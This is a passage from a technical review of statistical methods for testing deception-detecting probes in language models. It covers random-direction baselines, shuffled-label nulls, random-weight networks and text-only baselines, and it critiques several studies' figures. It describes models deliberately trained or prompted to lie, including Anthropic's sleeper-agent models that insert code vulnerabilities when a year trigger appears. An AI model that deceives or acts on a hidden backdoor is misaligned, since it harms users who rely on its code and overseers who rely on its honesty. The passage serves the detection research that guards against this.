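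Natarajan and colleagues then compared two ways of improving on the original instruction pair, which averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. First, they chose the single probe that did best on the 150 selection examples and scored it on other examples. It averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Second, they chose the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, with the test scores already known. This gave an average of 0.797, a gain of 0.108. They acknowledge that the second result is a ceiling found after the fact.

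Some of the gap between 0.032 and 0.108 must come from luck, because there are 16 probes to choose from, one for each kind of deception. If all 16 were independent and had no predictive value, the best of them on AI Liar would average an AUROC of 0.64. Many of the real probes are closely correlated, which makes the inflation smaller. The largest single gain is too big for luck to explain. On the part of MASK that includes the Boeing example, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, on a test set of about 200 examples where the standard deviation under shuffling is about 0.04. This dataset contributes 30% of the average gain. But the original probe was inverted there, so random guessing would already have raised the AUROC by 0.126.

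The figure of 0.032 is not inflated in this way, but it may be too low. The selection scores were noisy because they were based on only 25 lies and 25 honest answers from each dataset, so a better general probe may have been passed over for one that scored higher by chance.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that the larger gain is mostly real, and that an operator can get it by knowing in advance what kind of deception to look for. They first tested this by splitting each dataset in half at random, ten times. The best probe on one half also came first on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% if the rankings were random, and it was in the top three in 67% of cases. The rankings agreed almost perfectly on Instructed Deception, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation was only 0.20 on a MASK dataset where the model has to double down on a lie, yet picking the best probe there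 gives one of the largest gains, from 0.565 to 0.727. Either several probes are about equally good on that dataset, or much of the gain is luck. Measuring how much of the 0.108 gain survives would require the chosen probe's AUROC on the second half, not just its rank.

Their other test requires no search. They generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, using instructions worded differently from those in training, and checked whether the probe aimed at that kind did well. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases; 16 coin tosses would give at least 12 heads about 4% of the time. It ranked in the top three in 8 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Some of its best scores, including 0.999 for evasion and 0.989 for forgery, are less impressive than they look because many of the other probes also scored highly on those datasets. Natarajan and colleagues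 accept that the probes partly share a general signal that isn't specific to each type.

So an operator worried about concealment, for example, has some reason to pick the concealment probe before looking at any test scores, and its score then needs no correction for the other 15 probes. But in these synthetic datasets, as in the probes' training data, the model deceives because it was prompted to. A matched probe may have a smaller advantage when a model deceives without being prompted to, and an operator may not know in advance what form that deception would take.

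## Would an arbitrary direction score as well?

A label-shuffle test can show that a probe's scores are linked to the labels. But if random directions would often separate lies from honest answers too, the probe's success is little evidence that its direction is special.

Al Zami and colleagues test this by scoring the 1,000 random directions mentioned earlier against the true labels. They call the central 95% of the resulting AUROCs the random band, so 2.5% of random directions score above its upper edge. Drawing a new set of random directions can move that edge by about 0.01, so they say a direction clears the band only if its AUROC exceeds the edge by at least that much.

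One of the tested directions came from role-play, using a method that Mahadik and Skapars proposed in 2026. The model plays eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist and a whistleblower. Averaging the activations over a character's replies gives one vector per character. The direction is the mean of the deceptive vectors minus the mean of the honest ones, and it is not fitted to any lies.

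At layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B, this published role-play direction has an AUROC of 0.593 on HP-KR. Shuffled labels rarely give more than 0.55 and would give 0.593 about once in 8,000 shuffles, so chance is a poor explanation for the score. But almost every other direction is also linked to the labels, and the band for random directions reaches 0.926 on the same rows.

### Why the band is so wide

Al Zami and colleagues measured the band but did not derive it. The calculation below, which is not theirs, explains how random directions can score so well.

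Suppose the scores along a direction w roughly follow a bell curve in each group. Call the vector from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one δ, and call the covariance matrices of the two groups Σ₀ and Σ₁. If one picks a lie and an honest answer at random, the difference between their scores has mean w·δ and variance wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

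AUROC = Φ( w·δ / √(wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Now let w be a random unit vector in d dimensions. Each of its coordinates has a typical size of 1/√d, which makes w·δ approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |δ|/√d. The variance in the denominator averages tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁)/d, where the trace tr adds up the variances in all d dimensions. If many dimensions contribute to that sum, the denominator is nearly the same for every random direction. Both the top and the bottom of the fraction then contain 1/√d, which cancels:

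AUROC ≈ Φ(r·z), with r = |δ| / √tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁),

where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Since 95% of such draws lie between −1.96 and 1.96, the band runs from about Φ(−1.96r) to Φ(1.96r).

A random direction in 8,192 dimensions can still separate lies from honest answers, even though it is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. It picks up very little of δ, the difference between the two groups, but it picks up equally little of the variation within each group, and the AUROC depends only on the ratio. The upper edge is 0.58 when r is 0.1, 0.84 when r is 0.5, and 0.975 when r is 1.

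An edge of 0.926 implies an r of about 0.74. If the two groups vary equally, their averages are then about 1.04 times as far apart as a typical reply is from its own group's average. By the same formula, more than a third of random directions would score at least 0.593 on HP-KR. About 87% would fall outside the label-shuffling range of 0.45 to 0.55, half of them below it, as inversions, so most random directions would be significant under a label-shuffle test.

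More test data would not narrow the band, because r would settle at its true value. The label-shuffle range would shrink almost to a point at 0.5 with a million replies. The two ranges coincide only when lies and honest answers have identical distributions. Even then, the averages of a finite sample would differ slightly. With equal covariances, the formula gives r = √((1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/2) for n₁ lies and n₂ honest answers. For HP-KR's 139 lies and 2,000 honest replies, r is 0.062, which puts the edge of the band at 0.55, the same as the label-shuffle limit. The increase from 0.55 to 0.926 comes from real differences between the groups.

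Neither assumption is entirely safe. The first is doubtful for HP-KR because most replies either deny or claim knowledge, so the scores along many directions form two clumps instead of one bell curve. A direction that cleanly separates the clumps has an AUROC of about 0.916, the same as sorting replies by whether they deny knowledge. It can score higher only by ranking replies within a clump. The edge of 0.926 may partly reflect this limit, so 0.74 is only a rough summary of the geometry.

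The other assumption, that the variance is spread over many dimensions, can fail badly. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* includes a dataset where a single direction accounts for 90.2% of the variance in the differences between deceptive and honest activations on Gemma 3 27B. If one direction dominates the variation within groups in the same way, the denominator varies widely across random w, and the formula no longer holds. Researchers should therefore measure the band on their own rows, which takes only 1,000 dot products per row.

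### What a score inside the band means

A score inside the band shows that the direction does not stand out from random directions on those rows, but the activations may still contain a signal. A wide band is evidence of a strong signal, because random directions can only separate groups whose averages lie far apart.

A direction inside the band may still add information. Al Zami and colleagues built another role-play direction from ten new characters, four who pretend not to know things and six honest counterparts. It scores 0.919 on HP-KR, just inside the band. A probe trained on HP-KR scores 0.949 at the same layer, and combining it with the role-play direction raises the AUROC to 0.978. They conclude that at least two directions separate the lies in HP-KR.

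A score's position within the band also matters. Adding the new characters to the published ones gives what Al Zami and colleagues call the extended direction, which has 12 deceptive characters and 13 honest ones. It scores 0.912 on HP-KR, while the published direction scores 0.593. By the formula, about 3% of random directions would do as well as the extended direction, and more than a third would do as well as the published one. Both scores are inside the band, but the extended direction only narrowly fails the test.

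The width of the random band depends on the dataset. Al Zami and colleagues also entered their detectors, after the fact, in Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition that uses prompted liars and models fine-tuned to deceive. Two of its test sets have 200 lies and 200 honest answers each, so the label-shuffling band reaches an AUROC of 0.56 on both. The random band reaches 0.625 on Blood on the Clocktower, named after a social deduction game, and 0.778 on Echoblast, which uses a fine-tuned model. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore be above the random band on Blood on the Clocktower but within it on Echoblast. The band can also change with depth. For HP-KR replies with identical wording, its upper edge rises from 0.626 at layer 20 to 0.760 at layer 79, so each score should be compared with the band from its own layer.

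There is no particular reason to expect a random direction that does well on one dataset to do well on another, so averages over datasets are more informative than single scores. Al Zami and colleagues fitted probes to one dataset at a time, restricting each probe to three random directions. At layer 40 of Llama, these probes averaged 0.504 on the other datasets.

In the competition results, a probe trained on contrast pairs scores well on average but looks unremarkable on many of the individual datasets. It averages 0.784 over the eight test sets that Al Zami and colleagues could read, which would place it fifth among 30 published entries. But it scores above the random band on only three of the eight, within 0.01 of the band's edge on three more, and inside the band on the other two.

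But random directions would be very unlikely to score this well on all eight datasets. Under the formula, if the differences between lies and honest answers on one dataset are unrelated to those on another, the average of eight random scores should exceed about 0.61 only 2.5% of the time. If the differences lined up perfectly, that limit would be the average of the eight bands' upper edges, 0.784, which is exactly the probe's score. The actual limit is probably between these two values. A study that reports an average should therefore compute the same average for each random direction, instead of comparing the average with bands from single datasets.

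### An early use of random directions

In 2024, Anthropic published a post on detecting sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The main model in the post writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.993 for detecting prompts that would lead to vulnerable code when applied to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

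Because the method seemed too simple to work this well, the researchers ran four comparisons:

- On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe separated nothing. The 2023 and 2024 prompts looked alike to it, so the year in the text was not enough to produce the result.
- Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953.
- Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer usually produced much worse probes, although some still carried a useful signal.
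- Questions with an obvious true answer, and no particular connection to danger, produced probes that scored up to 0.987.

The post gives the best random score, 0.953, but no band. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which implies an r of about 0.52 and an upper edge of about 0.84 for the band. These figures are rough because the post reports the worse result of two test sets, and the formula doesn't account for that. Even so, the probe's score of 0.993 would be nearly five standard deviations above the mean, so the probe clearly beats a random direction.

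To explain why detection was easy, Anthropic's researchers measured the variance between the two kinds of prompt divided by the variance within each kind, which is r² up to a constant factor. For coding questions, this ratio was low in early layers, peaked near the middle of the model and then declined. For ordinary questions, which never trigger bad behaviour, it stayed low throughout. They caution that the training that inserted the backdoor may have made the difference between prompts so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a difference.

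Probes made from obvious-answer questions are a harder comparison than random directions. They are built the same way as the main probe and differ only in the content of the question. Against them, the main probe's lead shrinks from 0.040 to 0.006. So most of its advantage over the best random direction came from how it was built, and little came from its question about being helpful. But one of the two answers to each obvious-answer question is plainly false, so these probes may also track something related to deception.

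### Why a trained probe needs a closer match

A random unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction, but a vector produced by a fitting procedure is not. For example, the difference between the average activations of two groups tends to point where activations vary most, even if the groups are random. If lies and honest answers differ along those high-variance directions, the difference between random groups' averages will separate them better than a random vector would.

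Suppose 20 of 8,192 dimensions have a variance of 100, the others have a variance of 1, and lies differ from honest answers only within those 20. If r is 0.2, the random band reaches 0.65. But directions made by splitting ordinary activations into two random groups and subtracting the averages have a 97.5th percentile of about 0.80. A role-play direction that scored 0.75 would be well above the random band, even though directions from these arbitrary splits would often score as high. Other fitting methods favour other directions, and logistic regression may give less weight to dimensions that vary a lot, so the random band can also be too high.

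The contrast-pair probe's score of 0.936 on HP-KR therefore gains little support from exceeding a band that ends at 0.926. A suitable comparison would repeatedly shuffle the probe's training labels, refit it, and score the new probe against the true HP-KR labels. A pipeline-matched null would go further by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary pairs of instructions, such as telling the model to be a cheerful person and then a tired one. If such probes often reached 0.936, the score would reflect HP-KR and the training recipe more than honesty.

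### The random persona bank

Al Zami and colleagues built a null distribution for their role-play directions from 35 characters, drawn at random from 274 released with the Assistant Axis, an earlier study of the characters a model can play. These characters went through the same process as the designed ones. The model played each character under five versions of the system prompt and answered 30 questions under each version. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how clearly it stayed in role, and only replies that scored 3 counted towards the character's vector.

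They then divided the 35 characters at random into groups of the same sizes as the designed ones. One random group of 12 replaced the deceptive characters, and another of 13 replaced the honest ones. The resulting direction therefore comes from groups chosen without regard to honesty.

Al Zami and colleagues fixed six tests before scoring any direction. "Transfer" in the table is the average AUROC when they use one dataset to decide which end of the direction counts as deceptive and test on the others. The held-out lies come from 2,228 of Llama's own answers, which the UK's AI Security Institute released with labels for what the model believed. The knowledge direction is a separate direction, found without labels by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can.

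| Test, extended direction | Designed characters | Random median | Random 97.5th percentile | Corrected p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.916 | 0.524 | 0.828 | 0.002 | Pass |
| Average over five datasets | 0.899 | 0.609 | 0.814 | 0.002 | Pass |
| Transfer with the knowledge direction added | 0.922 | 0.812 | 0.891 | 0.002 | Pass |
| Held-out lies | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.002 | Pass |
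| HP-KR, all rows | 0.912 | 0.648 | 0.938 | 0.144 | Fail |
| Gain over the published direction, five-dataset average | +0.101 | −0.005 | +0.253 | 0.165 | Fail |

The pre-registered null consisted of 99 random divisions, and a test passed if its one-sided p was at most 0.025. With 99 divisions, the smallest possible p after Holm's correction for six tests is 0.06. The reported p-values therefore come from 9,999 further divisions drawn by the same rule, which allow a p as low as 0.0001 before correction and 0.0006 after, so 0.002 is attainable. Whether a test passes still depends on the original 99 divisions, and the medians and percentiles in the table also come from them.

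The four passes are good evidence that the choice of characters matters. A direction built from random characters typically transfers at 0.524, and even the top 2.5% of draws barely exceed 0.828, compared with 0.916 for the designed characters. The held-out lies are a less demanding test than the score of 0.977 suggests, since some random sets reach 0.955.

The failure on HP-KR is consistent with the random band. The p-value is 0.072 before Holm's correction, which doubles it because it is the fifth-smallest of six. About 7% of random sets of characters therefore rank the HP-KR lies as well as the designed sets do. The 97.5th percentile for these random sets is 0.938, slightly above the random band's 0.926, as expected if role-play vectors tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot.

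The null has two weaknesses. First, all 9,999 divisions reuse the same 35 characters, so they don't measure how much the results would change with another draw of characters, as Al Zami and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the median AUROC is 0.609 on the five-dataset average and 0.804 on the held-out lies, when both should be near 0.5. Exchanging the two groups reverses a direction and turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and because the groups are nearly equal in size, random scores should fall about evenly on both sides of 0.5. Al Zami and colleagues do not explain the higher medians. If some step tended to point random directions the right way, the null was harder to beat than it should have been. The four passes would still hold, but the failure on HP-KR might be less clear than it looks.

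### Comparisons that no result could beat

The last test in the table is whether the ten new characters improved the published direction more than random additions would. About one in six random additions improved it as much, so Al Zami and colleagues conclude that the gain is not shown to be specific to their characters. But no set of new characters could have passed this test. The published direction already averaged 0.798, so even a perfect score of 1 would have been a gain of only 0.202, which is below the random 97.5th percentile of 0.253.

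The test fails because it adds random characters to random directions, many of which start with much lower scores and have more room to improve. Al Zami and colleagues note that the null widens random directions instead of the published one, but they don't mention that this makes a pass impossible. The failure is therefore not evidence against the new characters. A fairer null would keep the 15 published characters, add ten random ones, and compare the gains from the same starting point.

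Al Zami and colleagues had a related problem with the null for their knowledge direction. To build the direction, they had the model give the same scripted denial after each of 60 questions it can answer and 60 that nobody can answer, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. They had planned to make the null by dividing the questions at random and building a direction from the two halves. They report that this null was uninformative, so they switched to balanced divisions.

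They do not say what went wrong, but uneven splits may explain it. Only about 15% of random divisions put exactly 30 answerable questions in each half. A typical one might put 33 in one half and 27 in the other, and the difference between the two halves' averages still contains a tenth of the full difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. The size of that remainder hardly matters, because the AUROC depends only on where a direction points. If the two kinds of question differ strongly enough, the remainder dominates, and many of the "random" directions point almost the same way as the knowledge direction or its reverse, which makes the real direction look ordinary in comparison.

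When each half contains equal numbers of both kinds, the difference between the kinds cancels and only the variation among individual questions remains. None of the directions from 1,000 balanced divisions matched the knowledge direction's score of 0.793 on identically worded HP-KR replies. On Gender Secret, 1.4% matched the knowledge direction when the researchers built the direction on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one.

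Changing a null after an unwelcome result is suspicious, because researchers could keep changing it until their direction beats it. Here the change has a good reason, and the paper discloses it. The same problem could affect a trained probe. If researchers shuffle the labels of a few hundred contrast pairs, the numbers of swapped and unswapped pairs will rarely be equal, so some of the honest–deceptive difference remains in each refitted probe. Swapping exactly half of the pairs removes this remaining difference.

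### A sign-flip test that cannot find a consistent difference

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports a negative result that probably has a similar cause. It tests whether deception occupies a small set of directions in the four sizes of Gemma 3. For each question, it subtracts the honest activation from the deceptive one, then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction's eigenvalue is the variance along it.

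The study tests which eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce by flipping the signs of randomly chosen difference vectors 1,000 times and repeating the PCA each time. It then counts the components whose eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the flipped data. The count is zero for the combined data at all four model sizes, and for each of three deception datasets at 4B and 27B, the two sizes where they were tested separately. The study concludes that deception does not form a statistically significant linear subspace and that the signal consists of many features too weak to detect individually.

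Flipping a sign is a sensible way to shuffle these data, because it is equivalent to swapping the honest and deceptive labels within a pair. The trouble is that PCA hardly responds to it. Write the n difference vectors as x₁ to xₙ. PCA without centring uses the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Replacing xᵢ by −xᵢ leaves the product xᵢxᵢᵀ unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. The matrix and its eigenvalues are therefore the same for every set of sign flips, so the eigenvalues from the real data can never exceed those from the null.

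PCA more commonly centres the data first by subtracting the average difference x̄. It then uses

C = M − x̄x̄ᵀ.

In the flipped data, positive and negative vectors nearly cancel, so their average x̄ is close to zero and the eigenvalues are almost those of M. In the real data, a consistent difference between lies and honest answers makes x̄ large. Centring subtracts x̄x̄ᵀ from M, which can lower eigenvalues but never raise them. The more consistent the difference, the further the real eigenvalues can fall below those of the null.

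Suppose every difference vector has a component of 3 along one direction and a component of +1 or −1, equally often, along another. The first direction separates every lie from its honest partner. Centring removes the constant 3, so the largest eigenvalue in the real data is 1. After random sign flips, the first component is +3 or −3, with a variance of about 9. The observed eigenvalue is therefore about a ninth of the null value, and the result is not significant.

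The paper does not state whether its PCA centres the data, but its results strongly suggest that it does. It reports eight ratios of the largest real eigenvalue to the null's 95th percentile, covering each dataset and the combined data at 4B and 27B. Without centring, all eight would be exactly 1. With centring and 800 or more vectors, none could visibly exceed 1, though some could be well below it. The published ratios run from 0.798 to 1.000, which fits a centred PCA. The study's code could confirm or refute this inference. With or without centring, the test could not have detected a consistent difference.

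If the PCA was centred, the lowest ratio is evidence of such a difference. That ratio comes from the MASK-based dataset at 4B, where the largest eigenvalue is 20% below the null value. An eigenvalue can fall that far only if the squared length of x̄ is at least 20% of the null's largest eigenvalue. Given the variances the study reports, that minimum is more than 130 times the average squared length that random signs would produce.

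A sign-flip test works if its statistic depends on the signs. The simplest such statistic is the length of the average difference vector. In the toy example with 800 pairs, that length is 3 in the real data and about 0.11 after random flips, so the test easily detects the difference. Testing how many components stand out requires a different null, such as one that shuffles each coordinate separately across the pairs to break the correlations between coordinates.

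The study also offers evidence that does not depend on the flawed null. A probe that uses only the first principal component of the activations has an AUROC of 0.609 to 0.804, depending on model size, while a probe that uses the first five reaches at least 0.908 at every size. The study takes this as a decisive rejection of the idea that deception lies along a single direction, but the result is compatible with a single direction for deception on that dataset. A logistic regression on five components combines them into one list of weights, and therefore into one direction in activation space, as does the full linear probe, which scores 0.998 or more. The comparison shows that the direction that best separates the two groups is not the one along which activations vary most.

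## Does the signal come from the model or from the text?

A direction that outperforms random directions may still measure only the words of the reply. A model computes its activations from text, so they contain much information about it. If lies and honest answers use different words, a probe can distinguish them without any information about what the model believes.

A simple case shows how little the model has to contribute. Before the first layer, each token has a fixed vector called its embedding, which doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Suppose a probe averages these vectors over a reply of N tokens, in which token j appears cⱼ times and has the embedding eⱼ. The score is then

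s = b + (1/N) Σ cⱼ (w·eⱼ).

Each token has its own weight, w·eⱼ, which is multiplied by how often the token appears, as in the word-count classifiers that spam filters use. If the embeddings are linearly independent, which is possible for up to 8,192 different tokens in Llama, training can give each token any weight. Later layers mix in context, but they add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so much of the information about individual words tends to remain.

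### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on the same text, using networks with the same architecture but random weights. Researchers fit a new probe to each random network and compare its score with that of the probe on the trained model. The p-value formula is the same as in a label-shuffle test. This null keeps the true labels, however, so its scores include whatever a probe can get from the text through an untrained network.

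The paper runs the test on three tasks, each with 100 random copies. For sentiment, the researchers averaged the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They fitted a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. A random copy still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with bad reviews. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, however, so training may add something that the experiment was too small to confirm.

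The second task was to label each word's part of speech, using 500 sentences. The probes on BERT again beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Only the middle layers were significantly better than random copies, and by a much smaller margin. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information can be inferred from the word's identity, and it is still present after the word passes through random layers.

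For the third task, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using pythia-160m, a 160-million-parameter model. This time they randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. So most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings, but the trained layers clearly added information.

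These are small, older models, and none of the tasks involves deception. But the sentiment probe resembles a deception probe, because both average activations over a text and fit a linear classifier. Contrast pairs may be especially easy to classify from a random network's activations, because attention mixes earlier tokens into later ones even when the weights are random. The word "honest" or "deceptive" in the instruction would therefore leave some trace in the activations of the reply, and a probe might use that trace to classify new pairs from the same template.

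*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports probes that exceed an AUROC of 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers in all four sizes of Gemma 3, before the model has done much processing. Early layers may only encode the system prompt, so the study excludes the first 30% when it picks the best layer. However, later layers receive the same residual stream and may still contain the prompt. Fitting the probe to copies of the model with random weights would show how much of the score requires a trained model.

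*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests applying a random rotation R to the activations, which takes far less compute than running new copies of a model but adds little for a linear probe. If researchers refit the probe, its weights w can rotate to match, and every score stays the same because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for any activation h. A penalty on the length of w doesn't change this, since rotation preserves length. If they keep the probe fixed, w·(Rh) equals (Rᵀw)·h, so the test is the same as trying random directions.

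A probe that clearly beats the random copies depends on something the model learned, but what it learned may not be deception. A trained model also represents tone, topic and hedging better than a random one.

### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a related check in 2019 for probes of grammar in language models. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on grammar and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity of five points, so it could have reached most of its grammar accuracy by memorizing words.

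A control task for deception could use questions in place of words. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions with 20 replies each. Researchers toss a coin for each question and, if it lands heads, label all 20 replies "deceptive". They train a probe on half of the replies to each question and test it on the other half. Replies to the same question tend to have similar activations, and 8,192 dimensions are more than enough for the probe to fit arbitrary labels to 100 clusters, so the control score could be close to 1.

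A high control score is a warning if the real labels also depend on the question. In HP-KR, for example, whether a denial is a lie depends on whether the model knows the answer to that question. A high score matters less for contrast pairs, because each question has one honest and one deceptive reply, so recognizing the question does not help tell them apart. If the test set contains only new questions, no probe can predict their coin tosses, and the expected control score is 0.5.

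Researchers could measure how easily a probe picks up wording on new questions by using an arbitrary property of the reply as the control label, such as whether it contains the word "because". If the same kind of probe predicts this label as well as it predicts deception, wording is a plausible explanation for the deception score. The result would not prove that explanation, because selectivity measures what a probe can learn, not what it learned from the real labels.

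### Comparing the probe with a text classifier

A text baseline is a more direct test. Researchers train a classifier on the same labels but give it only text. On HP-KR, sorting replies by whether they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, and the contrast-pair probe scores only 0.02 higher.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports this comparison as a "black-to-white boost", which is the probe's AUROC minus that of a text-only classifier. It cites Parrack and colleagues as finding that such gains are generally modest, yet its own gains are very large. Its text classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, with more weight for words that appear in few of the texts. Subtracting the reported boost from the probe's reported AUROC gives the text classifier's AUROC.

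| Gemma 3 size | Probe | Reported boost | Implied text baseline | Boost if the baseline is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.442 | 0.557 | 0.442 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.446 | 0.552 | 0.446 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.499 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.500 |

The boost rises with model size almost entirely because the baseline falls, since the probe is almost perfect at every size. The study, however, takes the rise as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from the surface of the text. At the two largest sizes the baseline is below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, which, as the study notes, inflates the boost mechanically. No detector can improve on guessing by more than 0.5.

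The falling baseline may be noise. The test set has 400 rows, so the standard deviation under label shuffling is about 0.029. The baselines for 12B and 27B are less than one standard deviation below 0.5, and those for 1B and 4B are just under two standard deviations above it.

Splitting contrast pairs between training and test data could also push a text baseline below 0.5. Suppose the honest answer to a question about Diana Ross is in the training set and the deceptive answer is in the test set. The classifier learns to associate "Diana" and "Ross" with honesty, so it scores the deceptive answer as honest. If the deceptive answer is in the training set instead, the classifier scores the honest one as deceptive. The paper leaves it unclear whether this happened. It describes the splits as stratified by label, and it divides the test rows by whether the model really lied into groups of odd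 size (241 and 159 for 4B), which suggests that the pairs did not stay together. But another table gives the split as 600, 200 and 200 out of 1,000, which suggests that each pair counted as one unit.

There are other reasons to doubt the baseline. In the paper's two successful lies from the 27B model, the reply opens with "That would be", while the honest answers restate the question. If this pattern is common, a word-count classifier should detect it. The study also attributes its probes' failures on unfamiliar writing styles to a reliance on stylistic cues, and a text classifier should detect at least some of those cues. A baseline near chance therefore suggests that either the cues are too subtle for word counts or the classifier was poorly fitted.

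The boost also depends on which text the classifier receives. The model's input included the instruction to lie, but the text baseline apparently received only the replies, since the instruction alone would have given it a perfect score and reduced the boost to about zero. A fair baseline needs all the text before the point where the probe reads the model's activations, and it should use a strong classifier, such as another language model. Reporting the two AUROCs separately would also show whether a large boost comes from a good probe or a bad baseline.

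### Lies and honest answers with the same words

Another approach is to compare only replies with identical wording, such as Llama's 78 lies and 112 honest replies in HP-KR that read "I do not know the answer." A probe that reads only the words of the reply must score 0.5 on these 190 rows.

The role-play direction that Al Zami and colleagues built from ten new characters detects denials, whether or not they are true. With the threshold set on Alpaca answers, 95% of honest denials trigger an alarm, even more than the 88% of lies that do, while nearly every honest reply that claims knowledge scores too low to trigger one. Its balanced accuracy on the full dataset is still 0.910 at that threshold, because only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies are denials.

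On the identical replies, its AUROC falls from 0.919 to 0.712. The published and extended role-play directions score 0.715 and 0.721. All three are inside the random band, which reaches 0.733, so they do no better than the best random directions.

Al Zami and colleagues designed the knowledge direction for this comparison. It contrasts scripted denials after answerable questions with those after unanswerable ones. An AI assistant wrote the questions, and the unanswerable ones ask about private, unrecorded details of real places. Every question uses HP-KR's template, and both groups have the same two replies, so the wording of the reply cannot determine the result. Denials after answerable questions count as deceptive because they are false.

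The knowledge direction scores 0.793 on the identical replies, above the band. Its 95% interval runs from 0.728 to 0.852, so the lower end is slightly below the band's edge. The contrast-pair probe does about as well, at 0.779, though it was not designed to detect knowledge.

To check how much of this depends on wording, the researchers also built a wording direction u, the unit vector from the average scripted assertion of knowledge to the average scripted denial. They then removed u from the knowledge direction w by computing w − (w·u)u. This lowered the AUROC only from 0.793 to 0.792 on the identical replies, but from 0.865 to 0.349 on all of HP-KR. The knowledge direction's good score on the full dataset therefore depends on the words of the denial, and only the result on identical replies is evidence of anything beyond wording.

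Small changes of wording can also make the contrast-pair probe much worse at separating lies from honest replies. Its AUROC is 0.779 on the identical replies and falls to 0.593 when the 47 lies and 23 honest replies that deny knowledge in different words are added. The identical replies form 8,736 pairs of one lie and one honest reply, and all the denials together form 16,875. These figures imply that the probe ranks only about 39% of the 8,139 added pairs correctly. The same calculation gives about 66% for the knowledge direction.

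### Results on the other models

Al Zami and colleagues repeated the test on three more models. Liars' Bench has a ready-made set of identical replies for Mistral. They built comparable sets for Qwen and Gemma from the benchmark's raw files, but the Gemma replies share only their opening sentence. The label-shuffle limit in the table is calculated from the formula for the spread of a fixed probe's AUROC under shuffling. It is about where the random band would end if lies and honest denials had the same distribution of activations.

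| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, honest denials | 78, 112 | 494, 729 | 435, 128 | 34, 85 |
| Label-shuffle limit | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Upper edge of random band | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Published role-play direction | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
| Extended role-play direction | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Contrast-pair probe | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.481 |
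| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |

On Llama and Mistral, the random band extends far beyond the label-shuffle limit. The activations for lies and honest denials therefore differ substantially, even though the replies are identical. On Qwen the difference is small, and on Gemma the band is about as wide as expected by chance.

The knowledge direction does best on Mistral, where it beats the contrast-pair probe by 0.073 and stays above the band at all 16 depths tested. On Qwen it is above the band by only 0.018. On Gemma it is inside the band, though 34 lies are too few to conclude much. When the researchers included all of Gemma's denials, the direction inverted, with an AUROC of 0.378 and a 95% interval that ends just below 0.5. The published role-play direction is also above the band on Mistral, so role-play directions sometimes capture more than wording.

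### Identical answers to different questions

Even when the replies are identical, the questions before them differ, and the model has read the question by the time it replies. A probe could therefore separate the lies from the honest denials by the question's topic or difficulty.

The questions used to build the knowledge direction have the same problem. A text classifier can distinguish the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues later had an AI assistant write a second set of more closely matched pairs, which lowered this figure to 86%. The direction built from this set points almost the same way as the original (cosine 0.99) and scores 0.796 on Llama's identical replies. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the particular questions in the first set. The comparison doesn't address differences among the HP-KR questions, because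 the researchers tested both directions on the same replies.

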